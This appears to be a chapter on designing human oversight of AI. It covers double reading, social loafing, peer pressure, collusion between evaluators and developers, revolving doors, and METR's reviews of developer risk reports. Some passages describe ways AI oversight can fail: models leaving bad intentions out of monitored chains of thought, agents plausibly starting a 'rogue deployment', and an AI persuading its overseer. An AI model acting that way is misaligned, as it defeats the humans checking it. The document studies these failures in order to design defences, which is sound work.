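A successor may re-examine an overseer's work months later. An organisation can get a second opinion much sooner by having two people read every case, as many hospitals do with mammograms. But each reader knows about the other, and may relax, try harder or keep quiet as a result.

### The arithmetic of a second reader

Suppose two attentive reviewers read the same transcripts, each catches 80% of failures, and their mistakes are independent. Both miss a failure only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so together they catch 96%. If each relies on the other and catches only 50%, then 25% of failures get past both and together they catch 75%, which is fewer than one attentive reviewer would catch alone. Two reviewers do better than one attentive reviewer only if each still catches more than about 55%.

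These figures apply if the desk acts when either reviewer flags a transcript. If it acts only when both do, even two attentive, independent readers catch just 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. But acting on either flag almost doubles false alarms, from about 40 a week across the desk to 79.

Double reading also takes more staff time. The same ten people, working at the same pace, could read only 1,000 transcripts twice, and would catch 4.8 failures a week instead of the eight they catch by reading all 2,000 once. A second reader therefore makes sense for the riskiest transcripts, or for a desk that can hire more people.

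Adding still more readers can backfire. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, describe a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, in which each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. The same thing happens at the desk if each extra reader lowers everyone's catch rate by 15 percentage points:

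| Readers per transcript | Each reader's catch rate | Failures caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 65% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 35% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 20% | 67.2% |

### Experiments on shared monitoring

People tend to put less effort into a task when others share it, which psychologists call social loafing. In early experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined them. In 2007, Domeinski and colleagues looked for the same effect in people monitoring automated systems. Participants who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same system checked it less often than those working alone and were more likely to overlook its failures. The experiment did not compare the combined performance of a pair with that of one person, so it could not show whether a second person was still worth having.

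Cymek, Jahn and Manzey made that comparison with 36 people in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. Participants monitored an automated process while doing two other tasks, and could check each of its 144 diagnoses against the raw data. On average, people working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses, and people with a partner checked 85 each. Between them, the two partners covered 125 different diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. But if both partners had been as careful as people working alone, and had chosen independently what to check, they would have covered about 137.

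People who share a monitoring task seem to do better when they expect feedback on their own performance. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek told some participants that only their team's performance would count. Each of them found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and their pairs did no better than individuals. Participants who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, so their pairs did better than individuals. A desk that uses double reading should therefore keep scoring each reviewer separately on seeded failures.

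People may also loaf when the first inspector is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but then it missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five, while those working after the robot found 3.30.

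Both groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about the same area. The students working after the robot seem to have looked at the defects without taking them in, so a desk could not detect this kind of loafing from reading times or mouse movements. The second inspection was still useful. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and the students found another 3.30 on average, for a total of about 98%, compared with roughly 80% for students working alone.

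How much people loaf seems to depend on how good they think their partner is. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an earlier study in which the second person to check a document spent less time and missed more errors if the first checker had been highly reliable, but not if the first checker had been less reliable. A desk that always pairs newcomers with its best reviewer may therefore get little from the newcomers.

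### Guilt, shame and a shared bonus

Loafing is a case of free riding, in which someone enjoys the benefits of a group's work without doing her share. Kandel and Lazear (1992), in *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, asked how firms that share profits avoid it. In their model, a worker in a team of N people receives an equal share of what the team produces. She pays the whole cost of her own effort, and feels some discomfort if she does less than her colleagues expect. She increases her effort e until:

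V′(e) ÷ N + pressure(e) = C′(e)

V′(e) is how much the whole team gains when a reviewer works a little harder, C′(e) is the burden of that extra effort on her, and pressure(e) is how much discomfort it spares her. Without peer pressure, a reviewer on a team of N works too little because she gets only 1/N of the benefit.

Suppose the review desk pays a $200 bonus for each seeded failure caught into a pool that ten reviewers share equally. A reviewer who reads attentively catches two more seeded failures a week than if she skims, which adds $400 to the pool but only $40 to her own pay. If she needs $400 a week to make the extra effort worthwhile, peer pressure has to be worth at least $360 a week to her. To motivate her with money alone, the company would have to pay $2,000 per seeded failure into the pool, or about $64,000 a week when everyone reads attentively.

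Peer pressure can come from guilt or shame. A reviewer who feels guilty about letting her colleagues down will read carefully even if nobody could find out that she had skimmed. An organisation can encourage this guilt by building loyalty to the team. Shame depends on colleagues finding out, so to use it the organisation has to make each reviewer's effort visible.

Colleagues also need a reason to apply pressure. One reviewer's skimming costs each of the others $40 a week under a pooled bonus but nothing under a flat wage or individual bonuses, so without a pool they have little reason to complain. Even with a pool, whoever speaks up gains only $40 a week for having an awkward conversation, and the other eight colleagues gain the same amount without having it.

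Laboratory evidence broadly supports the theory. Corgnet, Hernán-González and Rassenti built a virtual workplace in which teams shared their earnings and found widespread free riding. Peer pressure reduced it even when team members could only watch one another anonymously, without meeting or making threats.

Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti tested peer pressure in a 2009 study of checkout records from an American supermarket chain. When a fast cashier joined a shift, the others sped up slightly. A 10% rise in the average ability of a cashier's co-workers increased her own speed by less than 2%. She sped up when fast colleagues could see her, but not when she could see them and they had their backs to her. This suggests shame was the cause, since a cashier who felt guilty or inspired should have responded to the colleagues in front of her.

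The cashiers earned an hourly wage but still had a reason to care how fast the others worked, because customers left slow queues for faster ones. Their effort was also easy to see. Reviewers can see how quickly a colleague clears her transcripts, but not how well she reads them, so seating reviewers together could push everyone to read faster and miss more.

If the desk shared each reviewer's catch rate with the team, peer pressure would push reviewers to read carefully instead. The desk should share these rates only rarely, though, because monthly differences between reviewers are mostly due to luck.

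### Uber's second test-vehicle operator

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system failed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, the operator had been looking at her mobile phone during the trip.

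Until a few months before the crash, Uber had put two people in each test car. The second person's main job was to record how the system performed, a task Uber later gave to the remaining operator. The Board found that Uber could have checked on its operators using video recorded inside the cars but rarely did. In the Board's view, removing the second operator made the consequences of this weak oversight worse.

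Nobody can know whether a second operator would have prevented the crash. Two people watching a system that almost never fails may both relax, as the Berlin experiments suggest, and someone typing notes might not have seen Herzberg in time. But it is much harder to watch a phone for long with a colleague in the next seat. The second operator probably helped keep the first one attentive, though this was not part of the job description. When Uber resumed testing on public roads, it went back to two operators and added a system that monitored the driver's attention in real time.

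An organisation that wants to remove a second reviewer should therefore find out what that person does informally as well as what the job description requires. Before making the change permanent, it could also plant failures deliberately and compare the share caught with and without the second reviewer. A car company would have to run this test on a closed track or in a simulator, but a review desk could run it during normal work.

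### When colleagues discourage alarms

Peer pressure can also stop people from reporting problems. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants to say which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, but participants agreed with the actors about a third of the time. They agreed much less often when they wrote their answers privately, or when one of the actors gave the right answer.

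A reviewer's decisions are rarely as clear-cut as judging the length of a line, and her colleagues may have more experience than she does. A junior reviewer who disagrees with a senior one may conclude that she has misunderstood the transcript. Cymek cites interviews in which hospital staff said they deferred to authority when double-checking drug doses and skipped the check when short of time.

The theory of Kandel and Lazear also explains why a shared deadline is dangerous. Suppose the company promises each of the ten reviewers $2,000 if a new AI agent launches on Friday. A reviewer who reports a failure that delays the launch loses $2,000 and costs her nine colleagues a total of $18,000. Her colleagues all benefit if she stays silent, and they can easily see when she reports a failure. The company should exclude reviewers from any bonus that depends on a release date and avoid putting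 them on a team whose members will all blame them for a delay.

Deadlines can have this effect even without a bonus. In January 1986, the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* was due to launch, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it after a private discussion. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The pressure came from a customer and managers as well as colleagues, so better teamwork among the engineers might not have been enough to stop the launch.

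### Separate judgements and named dissenters

The simplest protection against conformity is to have each reviewer record a verdict and her reasons before she sees anyone else's. The software can then reveal the verdicts and let the reviewers discuss any disagreement. Anyone who changes her verdict has to explain why, and the software keeps the original, so a manager can see whether junior reviewers almost always give way to senior ones.

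Blind second reading, in which the second reader does not see the first one's verdict, may also reduce loafing. Cymek tested it in two experiments with simulated mammograms, in which people searched for rare letters hidden in visual noise. In the blind version, with 60 people, neither first nor second inspectors put in less effort than those working alone. Pairs found 70.9% of the targets, compared with 39.8% for individuals. Two inspectors working independently, each with the individuals' detection rate, would together have found about 64%.

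In the other version, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from the first inspector. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors, who knew somebody would see their work. The marks were accurate until the final quarter of the session, when all nine targets were left unmarked. Pairs still found about 67% of those nine, close to the 70% that blind pairs found in their final quarter. Second inspectors who could see the marks also raised fewer false alarms than people working alone.

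Blind reading did not clearly increase the number of targets found, and sharing marks led to fewer false alarms, so the case for blind reading is weaker than it first appears. However, an earlier experiment, in which people did several tasks at once, found that second inspectors checked less and missed more when they could see a reliable partner's results. Busy reviewers at a desk are probably closer to that situation. Cymek cites studies of real mammograms with conflicting results on whether double reading finds more cancers at all. One that compared blind and non-blind reading found slightly more cancers with blind reading, but also slightly more false alarms.

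Some decisions need a meeting, such as whether a new agent is safe to release. The chair could ask someone whose written verdict was already critical to argue against release, and appoint another person only if there is no such critic. Naming someone means that nobody has to volunteer for an unpopular role. It might also encourage others who have doubts, since a single ally made dissent much easier in Asch's experiments. A real critic is better because experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people think less carefully in response to someone playing a part than to someone who really disagrees.

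### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside reviewer can also examine a developer's own assessment of its models. In summer 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR both reviewed the draft. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic and METR exchanged questions and revisions from 20 August until late October.

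METR's most useful question was about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A model that is penalised in training for what it writes there may learn to leave out its bad intentions, so people who monitor the reasoning would not see them. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic first replied that there had been negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

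An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant and nine minor ones, and some of these are new, so more of the original issues had gone than the totals show. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also added to the public report a summary of some evidence it had removed for commercial reasons. The review made the argument for the report's main conclusion more accurate, but METR agreed with that conclusion, which was that the risk was very low.

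METR still thought Anthropic was too confident in places. For example, a model might recognise a test or hide a misaligned goal without writing about it in its reasoning. METR thought this was unlikely to create a significant risk, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

The process protected METR's independence in some ways but not others. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so that they could not simply repeat those answers. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also received a draft of the internal team's review soon after starting, so it could see another reviewer's judgments while forming its own. The draft may have saved METR time,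 but METR could have written down its own concerns before reading it.

Anthropic had the right to review METR's text for confidential information before publication, and asked for no changes. The conclusion was favorable to Anthropic, so this is weak evidence of how the process would handle a critical one. METR's comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was a harder test, and METR published its criticism.

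### Paying reviewers for agreement

When nobody knows the right answer, an organisation can score a reviewer by comparing her report with a colleague's. Economists call this peer prediction. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a version that pays people according to how well their reports predict other people's. If everyone else reports honestly, a person does best by reporting honestly too. But people can also do well by all giving the same report, regardless of what they have seen.

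This weakness is serious when failures are rare. Two attentive reviewers who each catch 80% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of sound transcripts will agree on 95.9% of transcripts, while two who approve everything without reading will agree on 100%. A desk that paid for simple agreement would therefore pay reviewers more for approving everything than for reading carefully.

Later versions subtract the agreement expected by chance. The desk can estimate this by comparing one reviewer's verdict on a transcript with her colleague's verdict on a different one. Approving everything then earns nothing, but reviewers can still agree on a shortcut. For example, if 2.4% of transcripts involve a refund above a certain amount, both reviewers could flag exactly those.

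| What both reviewers do | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read attentively | 95.9% | 95.3% | 0.6 points |
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Flag every large refund | 100% | 95.3% | 4.7 points |

The shortcut earns nearly eight times as much as honest reading. Reviewers might arrive at it without discussing it, by noticing which flags their colleagues tend to share. A sudden drop in agreement is still a useful warning sign, since it may mean that two people have started to interpret a rule differently. But pay should depend on seeded failures, and back-checks should test whether reviewers who agree are also right.

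### Reviewers who share an AI assessment

Reviewers may also agree because they all consult the same AI system. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) analyses this problem for academic journals, which usually ask two or more experts to review a manuscript. If two reviewers see the same AI assessment, they may repeat its mistakes and investigate the same things. The assessment can therefore improve each review but leave the editor with less information overall. Gans argues that giving it to only one reviewer can work better than giving it to both or neither.

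Suppose the desk adds an AI summary to each transcript, and the summary leaves out the crucial step in 10% of failures. A reviewer who relies on it misses all of those but catches 95% of the rest, which raises her overall catch rate from 80% to 85.5%.

| Who sees the AI summary | Failures caught by at least one of two reviewers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 96.0% |
| Both | 89.8% |
| Only one | 97.1% |

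Giving the summary to both reviewers makes the pair perform worse, although a manager who measured each reviewer separately would conclude that everyone should have it. If only one reviewer has the summary, the other still catches 80% of the failures it hides. That advantage disappears if the reviewer without the summary privately asks a similar AI system for help. Gans notes that when reviewers already do this, an official assessment may help by replacing some of that private use.

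Journals can compare these policies without knowing how good each manuscript is, by randomly varying who receives the assessment and measuring how much the reviewers disagree. A review desk can test the policies more directly with seeded failures, including some that the AI summary leaves out. Withholding the summary until both reviewers have submitted their verdicts keeps them from copying it, but their work may still not be fully independent because, as Gans points out, reviewers who know in advance which issues the AI will check may change what they investigate.

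## Preventing collusion between overseers and developers

An overseer may agree to drop or soften a finding in return for a favor from the team she oversees. This can do more harm than two reviewers agreeing on a shortcut, which only exploits their employer's bonus scheme. Economists have studied deals between overseers and the people they oversee since the 1980s, mostly with auditors, inspectors and police officers in mind, and their models give a rough estimate of what it costs to keep an overseer honest.

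### Tirole's three-level model

In 1986, the French economist Jean Tirole described an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In AI oversight, these might be a regulator, an evaluator and a team at a developer. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence of what the agent did and sometimes finds nothing conclusive. Tirole assumed that she can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Most later models kept that assumption, according to *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008). For example, an evaluator who has recorded a model stealing passwords can leave the recording out of her report, but she would struggle to fake one that engineers could reproduce. Under this assumption, the supervisor can sell the agent only her agreement to hide evidence.

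Suppose a finding would cost the team an amount S, so the team will give up at most S to suppress it. Favours usually lose value on the way to the evaluator, because the team has to disguise them. It might spend $200,000 on a research project that improves her reputation by an amount she values at only $20,000. If k is what she gains from each dollar the team gives up, silence can bring her at most k × S. An evaluator who cares only about her own gain will report if the reward for reporting, R, is at least as large:

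R ≥ k × S

If a finding would cost the development team $1 million, and each dollar the team spends on favours is worth ten cents to the evaluator, the team could offer her favours worth up to $100,000 to her for hiding it. Reporting the finding must therefore be worth at least that much to her. The reward could be a promotion or a better reputation instead of cash. The risk of exposure also reduces the reward needed. If she faces a 10% chance of losing $500,000 for hiding the finding, she needs a reward of only $50,000.

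The principal can raise the reward, shrink the team's stake or make favours harder to pass on.

| Change | Team's stake | Value to evaluator of each dollar | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | 10 cents | $100,000 |
| Team keeps its launch bonus if a report delays the release | $400,000 | 10 cents | $40,000 |
| Ban on gifts and side jobs | $1 million | 4 cents | $40,000 |
| Both | $400,000 | 4 cents | $16,000 |
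| Penalty for the team doubles | $2 million | 10 cents | $200,000 |

Rewards for reporting also go to people who would have reported anyway. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) considers a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and must reward both for refusing bribes. If ten evaluators each make one serious finding a year, and nine would report it without a reward, paying $100,000 per finding costs the principal $1 million a year and changes only one person's behaviour. Tolerating occasional collusion may then be cheaper, although dishonest auditors make the threat of an audit less effective at deterring misconduct.

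Reducing what developers stand to lose from a bad report has a drawback if it means going easy on a team that caused a failure. Changing the launch bonus is a better first step, because withholding it when a report delays a release punishes honesty more than carelessness.

Favours may not always be worth ten cents on the dollar. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) argues that the cost of making a secret deal depends on how much is at stake, so a principal should not assume that an estimate based on small findings also holds for large ones.

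An evaluator could also agree to stop looking, so that she never has a finding to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. In the example, suppose a proper search costs her $10,000 in effort and has a 20% chance of finding the failure. If she doesn't look, she saves the $10,000 and still gains the favours, so the reward must rise by $10,000 ÷ 0.2 = $50,000, to $150,000. If the search took only $2,000 in effort and succeeded half the time, an extra $4,000 would be enough. The paper likewise finds that a principal can ignore this kind of deal when supervision costs little and is likely to produce information. When supervision costs more, seeded failures help, because an evaluator who has stopped looking will miss them.

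### Occasional outside audits

A principal can also guard against collusion by bringing in an outside auditor. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) compares internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who cost money but never collude. The best contract may use the internal auditor every time and the external one at random.

The 10% chance of exposure in the example could come from such an audit. That chance halves the reward from $100,000 to $50,000, but the audits may cost more than the smaller reward saves. If one evaluation in five produces a serious finding, the smaller reward saves an average of $10,000 per evaluation. Having outsiders audit one evaluation in ten, at $200,000 per audit, costs an average of $20,000 per evaluation. The audits would pay for themselves only if they also found enough failures that the evaluator had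 honestly missed, or if serious findings were twice as common.

Kofman and Lawarrée also show that maximum deterrence is undesirable in their model, even when auditing is free. A manager who faces a harsher penalty will pay a larger bribe to avoid it, as in the table's last row, so preventing collusion costs more.

The main weakness of applying this to AI is that it assumes external auditors never collude. A second evaluator may depend on the developer just as the first does, so the second evaluator should at least have no prospect of work from that developer.

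The principal must also carry out the audits, even though checking looks wasteful once everyone behaves well, as in the inspection game. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) find that when principals cannot commit to auditing in advance, an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, even when penalties for fraud are very stiff. A contract could therefore fix the number of outside audits and use a public random draw to choose which evaluations they cover.

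### Secret rewards

A developer can easily bargain for an overseer's silence when both know what the overseer would gain by reporting. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) propose giving overseers different incentives and keeping each overseer's incentives secret from the people they watch.

Suppose a team gains $400,000 by skipping a required safety test and loses $1 million if the evaluator reports it. The evaluator receives extra pay, which she loses if the principal discovers that she hid evidence, and the chance of discovery is 50%. If everyone knows that the extra pay is $80,000, staying silent costs her $40,000 on average. If each dollar the team spends on favours is worth ten cents to her, the team must spend $400,000 to make up for that loss. This uses up everything the team gains by skipping the test, so it has no reason to skip it.

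The principal can get the same result for less by secretly giving the $80,000 to a random 40% of evaluators and no extra pay to the rest. A team that offers a small favour will win over the 60% with nothing to lose, but the other 40% will report it, so its average gain is $400,000 − 0.4 × $1 million = $0. A team that offers enough to satisfy every evaluator spends its whole $400,000 gain. The average extra pay falls from $80,000 to $32,000, and using more than two secret pay levels would bring it down to about $19,000. In this simple version of the model, random pay saves more than half the cost whenever the penalty is at least twice the gain from breaking the rule.

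Undercover inspectors work in a similar way. In New York's Operation Ampscam, police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Contractors could no longer assume that an inspector would accept a small bribe.

The savings depend on the principal sticking to the random draw and on evaluators being unable to prove what they earn. Both conditions may be hard to meet in a field where a few dozen people know one another and an evaluator on the lower rate might resent it. Evaluators also differ in how strongly they object to taking a bribe, and Ortner and Chassang show that these differences make bargaining risky for whoever offers the bribe, even without random pay. If strong scruples are more common than weak ones, adding randomness can do harm, and the principal should pay everyone the same.

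Ortner and Chassang suggest testing a scheme of secret pay rates by comparing evaluators who already have different rates, while developers' behaviour stays the same. If those on the higher rate report more violations, moving a few more people to that rate should reduce violations. If the budget is fixed, raising some people's pay means cutting other people's, so the principal also has to account for the reports it loses from the second group. Counting reports is a poor test, because fewer reports could mean that developers are behaving better or that more evaluators are taking favours.

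### Extortion and invented findings

A large reward for findings can tempt an overseer to invent them, or to demand favours for not doing so. Khalil and colleagues use the example of police officers to show that this risk depends on how easily a finding can be faked. A reward for catching drunk drivers makes an officer less willing to take a bribe, and a blood sample makes it hard to accuse a sober driver. The same reward for catching drivers who run red lights may lead a corrupt officer to accuse innocent ones, since it is often his word against theirs.

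Findings about AI systems also vary in how easily they can be checked. Suppose an evaluator earns $100,000 for a finding, and an independent check would expose an invented one 80% of the time. A penalty of $25,000 would make inventing one unprofitable, because the expected penalty (0.8 × $25,000) equals the expected reward (0.2 × $100,000). If she claims instead that a model "seems deceptive", a check might refute her only 20% of the time, and the penalty would have to be $400,000. A principal should therefore pay large rewards only for findings that someone else can reproduce, and pay a flat fee for judgements.

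An evaluator can extort a team even if she cannot forge evidence on her own. If she has proof that the team ran a required test, she could threaten to hide it and report that her evidence was inconclusive. This threat is not credible if an inconclusive report earns her nothing.

The threat becomes credible if she and the team could forge the proof together. Suppose the team would gain $300,000 from a favourable report and, to prevent forgery, the principal must pay her $30,000 more for an inconclusive report than for a favourable one. An evaluator with real proof can then earn $30,000 by hiding it, so she can demand a favour from a team that did nothing wrong. Paying her the same for either report would end the extortion but make forgery worthwhile again. The principal can prevent both only by making less depend on the report, which weakens the team's incentive to run the test.

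Khalil and colleagues conclude that a principal should always prevent extortion but may sometimes do best to allow bribery. Extortion punishes people who behaved well, whereas a team that pays a bribe to hide bad behaviour is at least penalised for it. This reasoning is a poor guide when a hidden failure could hurt the public, because the bribe leaves a dangerous system in use.

### Measures against cartels

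Competition authorities have long experience of breaking up secret deals. Idowu and colleagues sort the measures people use against collusion into five groups. They mainly want to know which ones could stop AI agents from colluding with one another, but most could also apply to overseers:

- Sanctions: the World Bank barred one construction company from its projects for two years. A regulator could likewise bar an evaluator who sold a finding.
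- Leniency and whistleblowing: the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. If the first party to confess a deal escapes punishment, neither side can fully trust the other. An evaluator who confesses should also have to give up the favour, or she could collect it and then report the team.
- Monitoring and auditing: authorities use software to look for suspicious patterns in bids. A principal could check whether an evaluator's reports become milder just before her contract comes up for renewal.
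- Market design: in a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the others without their noticing at once. An evaluation team could publish joint reports that don't identify who raised each finding, so that a developer cannot tell whose silence to reward.
- Governance: some bidders must sign a certificate that they have not consulted their competitors, which makes lying easier to prosecute. An evaluator could sign a similar statement about favours and omitted findings. This group also includes staff rotation.

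Idowu and colleagues note that collusion is easiest when a few parties deal with each other repeatedly, the stakes are high, newcomers face barriers and outsiders cannot monitor them closely. The evaluation of leading AI developers has all of these features. Fines and certificates could deter explicit deals, but they would do less to prevent unspoken favours.

### Favours that nobody negotiates

A developer does not need to offer an evaluator anything explicitly if the evaluator already knows that a friendly relationship brings better access. Giving access can also be far more efficient than paying a bribe. An extra week with a model might cost the developer $5,000 in staff time but be worth $50,000 to an evaluator whose reputation depends on such work. Each dollar the developer spends is then worth $10 to the evaluator, rather than the ten cents it would be worth as a bribe. A ban on payments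 does not prevent such favours.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open about this pressure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made one very hard to shut down.

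The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the project without METR telling anyone. A company that expected to look bad could therefore have left to stay out of the report, and readers cannot tell from the list of participants whether any did.

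Companies could also remove or anonymise their private information. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits this judgement was subjective. The companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

METR says that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this dependence affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and had a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

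METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this. It says that no company redacted information important to those conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the work the most rigorous independent assessment to date of catastrophic risks from AI development. The report's main conclusion was also unflattering to the companies, which suggests that METR was willing to publish bad news.

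A careful evaluator would often drop a weak, marginal claim even if she had no relationship to protect. But METR may have held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones, and readers cannot check whether it did. In a future assessment, METR could give someone with no ties to the companies a list of every claim it left out, favourable or not, and let that person say publicly whether the omissions were biased. It could also name every company that starts the process. METR says that future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure.

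Overseers' own employers can also reward leniency. In *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter found that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. Analysts who were accurate without being too negative were about twice as likely to be promoted. An analyst there could learn to go easy on clients even if no client offered her anything.

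### The revolving door

An overseer may also hope for a job with a company she oversees, which often pays much better. Movement between oversight jobs and jobs in the industry being overseen is called the revolving door. People usually worry that overseers will be lenient to earn a job offer. But companies might prefer to hire people who have shown they are good at their work, which would give an overseer a reason to be more careful.

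Kempf (2019) found evidence of both effects at Moody's in *The Job Rating Game*. She followed the careers of 245 analysts who gave 24,406 ratings to mortgage-backed and similar securities between 2000 and 2009. About 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged deals rated by Moody's. She measured accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected each rating. A separate team made the corrections, so analysts could not hide their mistakes.

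Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products at the same time were 5.5 percentage points more likely to get these jobs, an increase of 78%. Banks may have hired the most talented analysts, so this alone does not show that the prospect of a job made them work harder.

Kempf therefore looked at times when an analyst's chances of a bank job changed for reasons unrelated to her own work. This happened when banks suddenly wanted more staff, or when colleagues who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated different products left for banks, a sign that people with her experience were in demand. A one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of a bank job improved the same analyst's accuracy by 38–44%.

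Optimism about a bank's deals made that bank more likely to hire an analyst, but general optimism did not improve her chances of a bank job. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, found a similar pattern by comparing analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. Before changing jobs, analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of the other companies they rated.

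Bank supervision provides more evidence against a simple exchange of leniency for jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, compared American states and found that more people left regulation during periods of intense enforcement, and even more joined it. If supervisors earned jobs by being lenient, fewer should leave for banks when enforcement is strict. The researchers think a better explanation is "regulatory schooling", in which people learn skills as regulators that banks later pay for. But counts of job moves can't show whether a particular supervisor went easy on the bank that later hired her, and the studies of rating analysts found a problem in that kind of individual case.

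Developers probably want to hire good evaluators for the same reason that banks want to hire good analysts. But Moody's later corrections showed fairly clearly which analysts had been accurate. If nobody rechecks an AI evaluation, a developer may find it easier to tell which evaluators were pleasant to work with than which were right. Rechecking evaluations and publishing the results would help careful evaluators find good jobs, which would make the revolving door less harmful.

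### Cooling-off periods and disclosure

A cooling-off period bars an overseer from joining a company she has watched until some time after she leaves her oversight job. This makes a job at the company less attractive as a reward, but does not remove the temptation. Suppose a developer would pay an evaluator $200,000 a year more than she earns now, and she expects to work for five more years. A one-year wait reduces the extra pay from $1 million to $800,000. If there is only a 50% chance that the developer will still want to hire her after the wait, the expected extra pay falls to $400,000.

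The wait also makes oversight a less attractive career. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of people who started in banking regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The best-educated people tended to leave soonest. Lucca and colleagues warn that restricting moves to banks could make it even harder for regulators to attract well-educated people.

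Kempf suggests that a ban limited to companies an analyst has recently rated would do less damage than a ban on the whole industry. Of the analysts she studied, 27% joined a prestigious underwriting bank, and roughly half of those (about 13% of all the analysts) joined one whose deals they had personally rated. A targeted ban would therefore have covered the moves where she found favouritism while leaving many bank jobs open.

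The difference between these bans is smaller in AI because there are few leading developers. The METR staff who worked on the Frontier Risk Report assessed four of them in a single project, so a targeted ban would bar them from most of the best-paid jobs for people with their skills. An evaluation organisation that wants such a ban may have to pay people while it lasts, or have each person examine only one or two developers.

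Disclosure rules let people take jobs with companies they have overseen but require the moves to be reported. Under the US Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, rating agencies must report when an analyst joins a company she helped to rate. The New Republic's *Why Credit Rating Agencies Go Easy* cites a count of such moves since January 2006: 82 analysts from Moody's, 24 from Fitch and 23 from Standard & Poor's. The moves were common, but the count doesn't show whether any of the analysts had been lenient.

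Disclosure is more useful if someone acts on it. When an evaluator accepts a job at a developer, a colleague with no ties to that developer could re-examine the work she did on it in her last year. Credit rating analysts favoured their future employers shortly before they moved. The evaluator should know about this rule from the start, and her contract could delay part of her final year's pay until the review is complete. An organisation short of qualified people could begin with these reviews and add a cooling-off period only for those who lead evaluations or decide what goes into the final report.

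## When the AI system influences its overseer

A developer can offer an evaluator a job or better access in return for silence. An AI system usually has nothing like that to give, but it can still affect what its overseer reports. "Collusion" is the wrong word for most of this, because an AI system can influence her without any exchange of favours, in three ways:

- Persuasion: the system's arguments, or its account of its own work, convince her that nothing is wrong.
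- Dependence: she needs AI to get through the material, so its mistakes become hers.
- Gain: she is better off if the system passes, because of her workload or her bonus.

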